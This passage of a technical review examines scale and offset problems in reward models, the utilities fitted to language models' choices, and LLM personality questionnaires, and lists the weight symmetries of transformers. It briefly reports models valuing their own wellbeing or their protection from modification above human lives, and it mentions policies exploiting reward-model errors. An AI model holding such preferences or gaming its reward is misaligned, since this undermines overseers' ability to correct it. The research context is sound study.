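| Bradley–Terry loss | Prompt offsets |
| KL-penalized training at a fixed β | Prompt offsets |
| Ranking language models by mean score on the same prompts | Prompt offsets; one positive affine transformation shared by all prompts |
| Keeping the top fraction of a pool of responses to many prompts | One strictly increasing function shared by all prompts |

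Scores can be restated so that they stay the same under every change in the first two rows. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) replace each response's score with the fraction of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score lower, counting ties as half. They show that training on this fraction with a KL penalty is the right way to maximize the win rate against the reference model. But the best responses to every prompt get a fraction close to 1, even if all the responses to some prompts are bad, so the restated scores don't help in deciding which prompts have the better answers.

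Offsets also cause trouble when developers combine several reward models by using the lowest score each response receives, which is a cautious rule. Suppose one model gives responses A and B scores of 2 and 1, and a second gives them 0 and 3. The minimum is 0 for A and 1 for B, so B wins. If we add 10 to both of the second model's scores, the minimum is 2 for A and 1 for B, so A wins. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) calls such minimums and medians meaningless for this reason. To fix this, the paper adds a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward 0. Ranking responses by their mean score would survive the offset, but the ranking could change if one model's scores were rescaled.

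### Filtering a pool across prompts

Developers also use reward models to choose training data, by scoring responses to many prompts and keeping the highest-scoring ones. Here is a pool of four responses to two prompts, each with a human rating from 0 to 4.

| Response | Human rating | Score | Score after adding 5 to prompt B | Score minus the prompt's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
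| A2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | −0.5 |
| B1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |
| B2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | −0.5 |

If we keep the two highest-scoring responses under the original scores, we get both responses to prompt A, with a mean rating of 3.5. After the offset, we get both responses to prompt B, with a mean rating of 1.5. If we center the scores by subtracting each prompt's mean, we get A1 and B1, with a mean rating of 3. All three sets of scores have the same Bradley–Terry loss and perfect pairwise accuracy.

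*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much this matters for real reward models. Its main test used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public dataset with four responses per prompt and a human helpfulness rating from 0 to 4 for each response. The test scored all 1,512 responses with a reward model, kept the top 30% and took their mean human rating. Random selection gives 2.83 and perfect selection gives 3.73. Six open reward models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, reached 3.20 to 3.33.

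They then centered the scores by subtracting, for each prompt, the mean score of twelve other responses written by two small language models. This made the selection worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, though it should have improved the selection if the original offsets had been arbitrary. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B lost the most, falling from 3.27 to 2.94 and losing three quarters of its advantage over random selection. Half of the responses it selected changed, and the added responses had a mean rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for those they replaced. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, two commercial chatbots that the researchers used as judges, lost 0.10 and 0.22 points.

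Centering also caused losses outside helpfulness ratings. On IFEval, where a program checks whether a response followed instructions such as a length limit, centering lowered the pass rate of the kept set by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. The loss was smaller on summaries of news articles, and one model had none.

A second experiment tested whether training can supply the missing information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models to predict ratings instead of the raters' choices. For the responses to one prompt, the mean squared error is the sum of two parts. The first is the variance of the errors, which doesn't change when an offset is added to the scores. The second is the squared difference between the mean score and the mean rating, which determines the offset. The experiment compared three versions that differed only in the second part: one used the correct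 mean rating for each prompt, one used mean ratings shuffled between prompts, and one left the part out. Each version was trained at two sizes and with five random seeds, using 5,239 prompts for training and 1,123 new ones for testing.

| Size and target for the prompt mean | Pairwise accuracy | Mean rating of the kept 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, correct | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| 1.7 billion, shuffled | 74.7% | 3.23 |
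| 1.7 billion, none | 76.1% | 3.23 |
| 0.6 billion, correct | 73.4% | 3.30 |
| 0.6 billion, shuffled | 73.7% | 3.18 |
| 0.6 billion, none | 74.2% | 3.20 |

At both sizes, the version with no target for the mean had the highest pairwise accuracy, but when used for filtering it selected worse responses than the version with the correct target. The gap was 0.12 points for the larger models and 0.10 for the smaller ones, with the same sign for every seed.

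Bradley–Terry training did worse still in a separate set of runs on preference pairs. At the larger size, the Bradley–Terry model's kept set was rated 0.18 points lower than that of the model with correct means. Picking the best of four responses to one prompt doesn't depend on offsets, and on that task the difference was only 0.02 points, within the margin of error.

The benefit of better filtering is less clear. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained one small language model on data selected by raw scores and another on data selected by centered scores, and two AI judges had no preference between them. But each model won only 50 to 51% of comparisons with the model without this training, so the test could hardly have detected a benefit from better filtering.

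### What the offsets contain

The training loss doesn't determine the offsets, but in trained reward models they aren't random. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from five language models and averaged the scores for each prompt. They then predicted the average from the prompt alone, using a linear formula on a standard numerical summary of its text. For one reward model, the formula explained 46 to 59% of the variation on new prompts. They suggest two reasons. Reward models are trained on many prompts with few responses each, so a single scale may be easiest to learn, and some responses, such as refusals, may get low scores whatever the prompt.

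A predictable offset can still be an artifact, like the 100 extra points for cookery. Hasanaliyev and colleagues successfully used their predictions to send each prompt to the most suitable of the five language models, but this doesn't show that offsets reflect quality, because an offset is the same for all five models and cancels. The *Poolwise* results are better evidence that offsets reflect quality, though they show that offsets reflect other things too. Across the HelpSteer prompts, the six reward models' mean scores correlated with the mean human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. On a successor dataset, HelpSteer2, human ratings barely differ between prompts, yet 34 to 64% of the variation in the models' scores lay between prompts. Most of the reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested on HelpSteer2 also gave clearly lower scores to responses to longer prompts, although the human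 ratings showed no such difference.

A correlation computed across all prompts can also overstate how well a judge chooses between responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 graded four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its grades had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels over the whole dataset, but only 0.27 within prompts. When it chose the best of the four, it achieved 21% of the improvement that a perfect judge would have made over random choice. This was partly because it used only about 20 different grades, so two thirds of the pairs were ties. In a separate test with two responses at a time, asking it directly which was better raised the figure from 21% to 61%.

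When a comparison across prompts is unavoidable, one can sometimes score both sets of responses under the same prompt. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a chatbot answers worse when a prompt mentions a woman instead of a man. A gap in mean score between the two prompts could come from the reward model's offsets, so they swap the gendered words in one set of answers and score both sets under the same prompt, where any offset is the same for both.

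### What pairwise accuracy misses

Pairwise accuracy, the usual measure on public leaderboards for reward models, survives more changes than most of the other uses in the table. It is a good measure for best-of-n, since a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best response. KL-penalized training survives fewer changes, so two reward models with identical accuracy can have very different effects in training. Judging reward models for training by accuracy alone repeats the mistake from the first section, where treating all order-preserving changes as harmless hid the difference between a cautious agent and a risk-taking one.

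In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) identify reward variance as a property that accuracy leaves out. It is the variance of the scores across the responses a given language model is likely to produce for a prompt. The usual training methods raise the probability of responses that score above the average and lower the probability of the rest, in proportion to each score's distance from the average. If three likely responses score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, training therefore changes the language model much less than if they score 0, 0.5 and 1, although the order is the same.

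They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the reward variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. In a simplified setting, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrong but scores one good response far above the rest. Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the variance, but multiplying them by k multiplies the variance by k², so they put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

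Their main experiment treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. They trained five new reward models on its preferences and made a copy of ArmoRM that kept every ranking but moved the scores closer together. They used each of these to train the language model Pythia-2.8B.

| Reward used for training | Accuracy on Pythia's own responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained reward models | 59–66% | 0.31–0.63 |
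| ArmoRM itself | 100% | 0.26 |
| Flattened copy of ArmoRM | 100% | 0.11 |

The true reward rose much more slowly with the flattened copy than with less accurate models. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of the trained reward models even beat ArmoRM. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's responses. The negative correlation may not hold in general, because there were only a few reward models and the researchers had built one to be accurate but slow. Accuracy still matters, and the average of accuracy and variance had the highest correlation with the gain, 0.94. With longer training, the true reward levels off sooner under an inaccurate reward model and may fall, as the policy learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

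Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the language model. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, and the reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward was not the same for every language model.

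## Comparing utilities fitted to language models' choices

Reward models are trained to score answers according to human raters' preferences. Researchers have also tried to find out what language models themselves prefer by making them choose between outcomes and fitting utilities to the choices. Like reward scores, these utilities have an arbitrary zero point and unit, and each model in a comparison has its own.

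John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the basic result about such numbers in the 1940s, for an agent that chooses between gambles. They assumed that the agent can compare any two gambles, that its preferences are never circular, that a small enough change in the odds never reverses a strict preference, and that mixing two gambles with the same third one in the same proportion doesn't change which of the two it prefers. Such an agent behaves as if it gave each outcome a utility and chose the gamble with the highest expected utility. Its utilities are unique up to a positive affine transformation, so they form an interval scale.

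Suppose an agent prefers a horse to a kayak and a kayak to nothing. We can pick any two numbers for the utilities of nothing and the horse, say 0 and 3. Then we offer the agent a choice between a certain kayak and a gamble that gives the horse with probability p and otherwise nothing, and vary p until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at p = 1/3, the kayak's utility must be 1. If we had picked 10 and 70 instead, it would be 10 + 60/3 = 30.

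The lists 0, 1, 3 and 10, 30, 70 therefore describe the same preferences, since multiplying the first by 20 and adding 10 gives the second. In both, the step from kayak to horse is twice the step from nothing to kayak. The horse has 3 times the kayak's utility in the first list but 2.33 times in the second, so that ratio doesn't measure anything about the agent.

Error-free choices between certain outcomes reveal much less. They fix only the order, which 0, 2, 3 would represent equally well.

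### Getting utilities from noisy choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used the noise in such choices to infer more than a ranking. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact, and presented them in pairs to 18 open and 5 proprietary language models. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked most questions ten times and in both orders. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm that refitted the utilities after each round and picked new pairs whose utilities looked close or whose outcomes had few comparisons.

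They fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as a fresh draw from a normal distribution each time, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and assumes that the language model chooses the outcome with the higher draw:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. The Bradley–Terry model has a similar curve but no separate noise level for each outcome. The fit improved as language models got larger, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle (x preferred to y, y to z and z to x). Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge with scale.

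Two changes leave every probability in the formula the same:

1. Add a constant b to all the means. It cancels in μ(x) − μ(y).
2. Multiply all the means and all the standard deviations by a positive number a. The numerator becomes a times as large, and so does the denominator, because √(a²σ²(x) + a²σ²(y)) = a√(σ²(x) + σ²(y)).

With hundreds of outcomes and many comparisons, these are in general the only such changes, so the means form an interval scale. In the example, means of 0, 1 and 3 with σ = 1 imply that the language model chooses the kayak over nothing 76% of the time and the horse over the kayak 92% of the time. Means of 10, 30 and 70 with σ = 20 imply the same percentages. Researchers often fix the scale by choosing a value for σ. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), for example, sets σ to 1 for all 500 items, so utility is measured in standard deviations of the noise.

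Thurstonian utility gaps, which show how rarely a model reverses a choice, don't have to match von Neumann–Morgenstern gaps, which show how much risk it will take. Mazeika and colleagues checked the match by fitting utilities to gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and comparing each gamble's utility with the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. The mean absolute error was smaller for more capable models, but it is in units of utility, so comparing it between models requires a rule for fixing those units.

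### Which published claims survive

We can now check the common kinds of claim by rescaling and shifting each model's utilities separately.

| Claim | Survives? |
|---|---|
| This model prefers a horse to a kayak | Yes |
| To this model, the step from kayak to horse is twice the step from nothing to kayak | Yes |
| A horse has three times the utility of a kayak | Only if the claim names a baseline, such as "no change" |
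| This model treats ten of X as equal to one of Y | Yes |
| The correlation between two models' utilities is 0.8 | Yes |
| The cosine similarity between two models' utilities is 0.8 | No |
| Model A cares more about X than model B does | No |
| Model A would give up more of Y for one X than model B would | Yes |

The fourth row covers the most widely quoted results of *Utility Engineering*, its exchange rates. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, appeared willing to trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. To get such rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utilities of different amounts N of each good:

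U(N) = a ln(N) + b

They then looked for amounts with equal utility. N units of X are worth as much as M units of Y when M = exp((a_X ln N + b_X − b_Y)/a_Y). Rescaling the utilities multiplies every a and b by the same factor, which cancels in the fraction, and shifting them adds the same constant to every b, which cancels in b_X − b_Y. Exchange rates within one model are therefore invariant.

Exchange rates between goods can still mislead, because there is no single rate when the goods' utilities have different slopes in ln(N), where N is the quantity. Suppose the utility of N units is ln(N) + 2 for X and 2 ln(N) for Y. Then one X is worth 2.7 Y, but 100 X are worth only 27 Y, or 0.27 Y each.

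The other problem arises when a model hardly responds to quantity. With a slope of 0.1 for both goods, a gap of 0.23 in b produces an exchange rate of ten to one, compared with 1.26 to one at a slope of 1. With σ = 1, a gap of 0.23 means the model chooses one unit of the favoured good over one unit of the other only 56% of the time. A rate of ten to one between two groups' lives can therefore come from a strong preference between the groups or from near-indifference to the number of deaths. The slopes show which of these two faults a model has.

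Mazeika and colleagues also dropped goods for which the curve's mean squared error was above 0.05. Doubling all the utilities would quadruple that error, so which goods are dropped depends on the units of utility.

*Utility Engineering* reports that models' utilities converge as the models get more capable, based on cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two utility vectors divided by the product of their magnitudes. This measure changes when a constant is added to the utilities. For example, two models that rank three outcomes in opposite orders, with utilities (0, 1, 3) and (3, 1, 0), have a cosine similarity of 0.10. Adding 10 to every utility raises it to 0.98. The correlation is −0.93 in both cases, because it subtracts each model's mean first. Centering each model's utilities beforehand fixes the problem, since cosine similarity then equals the correlation. The paper's second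 measure of convergence, the standard deviation of an outcome's utility across similarly capable models, depends on each model's units as well as its zero point.

### Whether one model cares more than another

Suppose that model A picks a cure for a disease over a new park 92% of the time and model B does so 64% of the time. If σ is 1 for both models, the utility gap is 2 for A and 0.5 for B. If B's σ is 4 instead, its gap is also 2. As with the careful and erratic delivery robots, we cannot distinguish these two cases by collecting more choices of this kind.

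Economists call this the scale problem in discrete-choice models, which they use to study decisions such as whether to commute by bus or car. Suppose commuters in one city respond half as strongly to both fares and travel times as those in another. They may care less about both, or factors missing from the data may play a larger part in their decisions. Economists therefore compare ratios of the fitted weights between cities, such as how much a commuter would pay to save a minute, rather than the weights themselves.

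Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models are more decisive, meaning their choices are further from 50%, and interpret this as a sign of more complete preferences. It could equally mean stronger preferences or less noise. The experimenter also controls some of the noise. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles the log-odds of every answer, which turns a 73% choice into an 88% one. With σ fixed at 1, the fitted utilities would grow even though the network is the same. In a robustness check on two models, the fitted means correlated above 0.99 across temperatures, but rescaling the utilities doesn't affect their correlation, so the check could not detect this growth.

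Some of the apparent noise is a systematic preference for one label. On close pairs, GPT-4o often chose whichever option was labelled A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured B. If a model always chooses the same label, averaging over both orders gives each option a choice rate of 50%. Mazeika and colleagues argue that choosing by label is how models express indifference when they have to choose, and the utilities predicted held-out choices better after averaging.

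Comparing strength of preference between agents requires an added convention, and the choice of convention can determine the answer. Here are utilities for two imaginary models, both with σ = 1.

| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 |
| A wetland recovers | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Doctors cure a disease | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Nuclear war | −3.2 | −2.0 |

Measured in units of noise, the wetland is worth twice as much to B as to A. Another convention gives each agent's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. Using only the first three outcomes, the wetland is then worth 0.25 to A and 0.20 to B. Adding nuclear war to the list widens both agents' ranges to 4 noise units and reverses the comparison, even though it has nothing to do with wetlands. The wetland is then worth 0.05 to A and 0.10 to B.

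Economists have long faced the same difficulty in comparing the utilities of different people. A convention for putting utilities on a common scale may be reasonable for a given purpose, such as giving agents equal weight in a vote, but the reason for choosing it has to come from outside the choices being fitted. Comparing trade-offs avoids the problem. Relative to no change, the wetland is worth a quarter of a cure to A and a fifth of a cure to B, whatever units each model's utilities are in.

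### One ranking or several

All of this assumes that a model has one set of utilities plus noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested that assumption on seven open-weight models. The models compared every pair within each of four sets of 50 items: jokes, people a runaway car might hit, the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes. The prompts varied in wording and in the order of the options.

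If every item has the same kind of noise, choices should satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. A model that usually picks x over y and y over z should then pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Nearly all combinations of model and task violated this by more than chance would explain, and the violations remained with the prompt and the order held fixed.

The test is less damaging to *Utility Engineering* than it looks, because a Thurstonian model with a separate σ for each outcome can also break the rule. If three outcomes have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3, the probability of choosing the first over the second is 92%, the second over the third 63%, and the first over the third only 74%. But such a model can't produce a true cycle, and some cycles did occur. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather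 than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers mix several consistent rankings, which can produce cycles just as a vote among people with consistent preferences can. In most cases, a mixture of up to five rankings predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and the half-lives. The researchers acknowledge that correlated noise could produce similar data and that nobody has independently confirmed the separate rankings.

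If they are right, a correlation between two models' utilities can be invariant and still be misleading. On the car dilemmas, Qwen 3.6 35B and gpt-oss-20b had similar overall rankings, although some of the rankings inside the mixtures disagreed. DeepSeek-R1 14B and gpt-oss-20b had dissimilar overall rankings, although some of the rankings inside the mixtures agreed.

### Changing the deployment context

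Mazeika and colleagues checked that their utilities stay much the same when the prompt is in another language, has typos, uses different labels or follows unrelated software logs. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the model's task. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between the same pairs of outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, and with no context. They could reason for up to 768 tokens before answering. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs of 50 outcomes ten times in each order under each of the five conditions, for a total of 122,500 choices.

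The overall rankings were similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. This is partly because the list includes outcomes as different as curing Alzheimer's disease and nuclear war, which would swap places in hardly any context. On average across the models, 60.8% of outcomes still changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Rankings within a category varied more. For Qwen3-30B, the ranking of outcomes about human lives had a correlation of only 0.42 between the two contexts that differed most. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing the modification of an AI above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions in which the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing for a vlog and for none in the other three contexts.

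Exchange rates were less stable than rankings. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to 0 in every context and calculated exchange rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five ratios was 2.47 times the smallest. These ratios are meaningful because each one divides two differences from the same baseline, so any change of unit between contexts cancels.

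These ratios compare utilities, whereas the exchange rates in *Utility Engineering* compare amounts with equal utility. The two agree only if utility grows in proportion to the amount. The largest of five noisy estimates will also exceed the smallest even if context has no effect. The typical shift between two contexts was smaller, a factor of 1.55. The ratios become very large when the outcome in the denominator is worth about as much as no change, which probably explains why one pair in twenty shifted by a factor of 38 or more. Using a large sum of money as the denominator avoids most of that problem, but the rate for human lives still shifted by a factor of about 1.9.

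A companion experiment suggests that these shifts are more than sampling noise. The models compared 15 countries on traits such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context altered the choices significantly in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the temperature. All five models also favoured poorer countries more when writing a vlog and richer ones more without a context.

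Changing the context differs from changing the frame because the model may actually choose differently when its input changes, even though its weights stay the same. No rule will therefore convert the utilities from one context to the other. A fitted exchange rate describes a model in a particular context, and the bare question that most studies use is one of many possible contexts.

### Whether the utilities predict behaviour

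In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities for seven models in four domains. Three domains concerned lives saved, classified by country, religion or animal species, and the fourth concerned political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in each of the 28 combinations of model and domain.

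The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a supposed competition. Each prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. In each of 8,400 pairs of prompts, one outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two resulting texts without seeing the promises.

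| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won | Significant effects, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against dispreferred | 51.2% | 0 |
| Strong appeal for effort, against none | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 |

The judges could evidently detect better work, and the models could produce it. Larger gaps in utility didn't help either. Harmful outcomes did have an effect, since texts written for a harmful cause beat those with no stated cause only 40.5% of the time.

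Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted utilities aren't desires that motivate the models. That seems right for effort on writing tasks in the models they tested, which didn't include the strongest ones. But a conscientious translator might work equally well for every client and still have views about which charity deserves a donation. Utilities seem to predict behaviour better when the behaviour involves a choice. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' donation advice and refusals followed their measured preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire.

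### Questionnaires and measurement invariance

Another way to compare models with each other or with people is to give them questionnaires. Psychologists who compare groups of people on a questionnaire first test for measurement invariance, meaning that people with the same level of a trait give the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. In the usual linear version, the answer to question i is

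Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the trait, such as extraversion, λᵢ is the loading (how strongly the answer responds to the trait), αᵢ is the intercept and εᵢ is noise. The tests go in steps.

| Level | What has to match between groups | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which trait | Saying that both groups have the same broad structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Comparing differences within each group |
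| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Comparing the groups' averages |
| Residual | Also the noise | Comparing how precisely the questions measure |

The loading is like a thermometer's unit, and the intercept is like its zero point. If a model agrees with every statement a little more readily than people do, its intercepts are higher, and it will seem more extraverted than a person with the same level of extraversion.

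Questionnaires guard against this with reversed questions, such as "I am introverted". Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) used them in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* to measure how much respondents agree with opposite statements. On a five-point scale, the bias averaged close to zero among a million people but was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. When the models answered as 100 different personas, their answers also did not form the five groups that human answers form, so even configural invariance did not hold.

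Newer, broader studies have found similar results. *GYROval* (2026) reports a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires. People who score high on the ordinary questions tend to score low on the reversed ones, with correlations of −0.69 to −0.82, but in the models the correlations were 0.61 to 0.81. Response bias explained 81 to 90% of the variance in the models, compared with 9 to 16% in people. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) found that scores in other languages differed from those in English by 5 to 20% in 43 of 112 categories.

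An average score similar to humans' is weak evidence that a model has a human-like trait. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a model that gives the same answer to every question scores near the middle of the scale, because the reversed questions cancel out the others, and human averages are also near the middle. They also found that the statement "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading on open-mindedness of 0.60 in a human sample but 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4.

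This gap has the same weakness as comparisons of decisiveness. The loadings are standardized, so they depend on how much the trait varies within each group. An item that responds equally to the trait in both groups, with equal noise, would have loadings of 0.60 for people and 0.25 for GPT-4 if open-mindedness varied about a third as much between runs of GPT-4 as between people. The pattern across traits is better evidence. For GPT-4, the item was about as closely related to neuroticism (0.24) as to the trait it is supposed to measure.

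Some results are more favourable when models imitate particular people. In *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025), a language model simulated male and female respondents. An index of fit (1 is perfect) was 0.954 at the configural step and 0.953 at the metric step, but fell to 0.932 at the scalar step. Differences within one simulated group could therefore be compared with differences within the other, but a gap between the groups' averages was doubtful. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared people with models given information about them. With only demographic information, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b kept the human grouping of questions, but there were problems in the tests of DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus.

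*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) rejects this standard, calling such tests of language models "trivial and irrelevant" because human cultures differ enough to fail them too. *GYROval* notes that a well-known index of human values fails scalar invariance between countries, and that its creator rejects the strict requirement. The failures among humans are a good objection to using invariance to grade how human a model is. But if the intercepts differ, comparing averages is as doubtful between two countries as between people and models.

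Forced choices prevent a general tendency to agree from favouring either option, but comparing two models' choices still requires both models to understand the options in the same way. A model could read "You receive a kayak" as a prize for the user, a line of fiction, or an absurd statement because the model has no body. If two models read it differently, the correlation between their utilities is still invariant to rescaling, but it no longer compares their preferences about the same thing.

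## Which changes of coordinates leave a transformer's outputs unchanged

Fitted utilities and questionnaire scores depend only on a language model's answers. Many other claims are about the weights and activations that produce those answers, such as the claim that neuron 17 in a certain layer responds to French text. As with the toy network in the first section, a transformer's weights can be changed without changing its outputs. A transformer has many more places where this is possible, and anyone testing a claim about its parts needs a list of those places.

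### Neurons and heads

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. An MLP consists of thousands of neurons, each of which computes one number from the residual-stream vector x and uses it to scale a fixed vector cᵢ. The MLP adds the sum of these vectors to the stream:

Σ f(x·aᵢ + bᵢ) cᵢ

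Here aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ are the weights of neuron i, and f is a simple nonlinear function. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so renumbering the neurons doesn't change the output as long as each one keeps its own weights.

Some neurons can also be rescaled. If f is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, multiplying aᵢ and bᵢ by 10 makes the neuron's activation ten times as large, and dividing cᵢ by 10 compensates. This generally fails for smoother functions such as GELU. But Llama, Qwen and many other recent models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies a nonlinear term by a linear one, x·aᵢ. Sweeney (2026) notes in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that this aᵢ can be multiplied by any nonzero number if cᵢ is divided by the same number. For example, a factor of −0.1 changes an activation of 5 to −0.5, but the neuron still adds the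 same vector to the stream.

The attention part consists of heads that work side by side. The layer adds up their outputs, so their order doesn't matter either.

### Queries, keys and values

A head uses four matrices. It turns the vector of token m into a query x_m W_Q and the vector of token n into a key x_n W_K. The dot product of the two determines how much attention token m pays to token n:

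score = x_m W_Q W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ

A head's attention scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix A, we can replace W_Q with W_Q A and W_K with W_K(A⁻¹)ᵀ, because the product becomes W_Q A A⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ. The head then multiplies a weighted average of the values x_n W_V by W_O and adds the result to the residual stream, so for any invertible B we can also replace W_V with W_V B and W_O with B⁻¹W_O. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) gives both rules. Whether one head has larger query weights than another therefore depends on the coordinates chosen within each head, but each head's query–key product does not change as long as the residual stream's coordinates stay the same.

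Rotary position encoding, which most recent models use to represent the distance between tokens, restricts A. It groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the distance, at a different rate for each pair. This puts a rotation R between the query and key matrices, so the product becomes W_Q A R A⁻¹ W_Kᵀ, and A and A⁻¹ cancel only if AR = RA. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that A may then rotate and rescale each pair but not mix different pairs. In a head with 128 dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters in A from 128², or 16,384, to 128, by the formula in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026). The freedom to change coordinates between the value and output matrices stays the same because there is no rotation between them.

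For typical weights, no other changes of coordinates leave an attention layer's outputs unchanged. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proved this without rotary encoding, and Tran and colleagues proved it with rotary encoding. "Typical" means that the matrices have full rank and that no two heads have the same query–key product. In models where several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, those heads must also share A and B.

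### Rotating the residual stream

All of these changes stay inside one layer. A change to the residual stream affects the whole model, because every layer reads from it and writes to it. Leaving normalization aside for a moment, suppose that a layer turns x into x + f(xW_in)W_out. For any invertible matrix G, replace x with xG, W_in with G⁻¹W_in and W_out with W_out G. The layer now computes

xG + f(xG G⁻¹W_in)W_out G = (x + f(xW_in)W_out)G

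which is the old result in the new coordinates. If we also multiply the input embeddings by G and let the output vectors undo it at the end, the model gives the same predictions.

Every layer has to use the same G because the skip connection adds x to the layer's output, so the two must be in the same coordinates. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) shows that using a separate rotation for each layer requires changing the architecture by adding a matrix to every skip connection.

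Normalization rules out most choices of G. Most recent models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, called a gain. The root mean square depends only on the vector's length, so G has to preserve relative lengths. That leaves rotations and reflections. (Multiplying the entire stream by one positive number also works, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the denominator.)

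The gains restrict G further. If two coordinates have gains of 1 and 2, swapping the coordinates only requires swapping the gains, and flipping a sign requires no change. But after a 45-degree rotation, the same scaling requires multiplying each new coordinate by 1.5 and adding half of the other, which gains cannot do because each one only scales its own coordinate. Sweeney proves that with explicit gains, the only rotations and reflections that work are signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip any of their signs. The proof requires that no two coordinates have equal gains in every normalization of the model, and Sweeney found no such pair in five public models.

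An engineer can remove this restriction without changing the outputs by multiplying each set of gains into the matrices that read the normalized vector and then setting the gains to 1. Every rotation then works. Ordinary software can run the new model, but if the original used the same vectors for input and output tokens, the new model has to store them separately.

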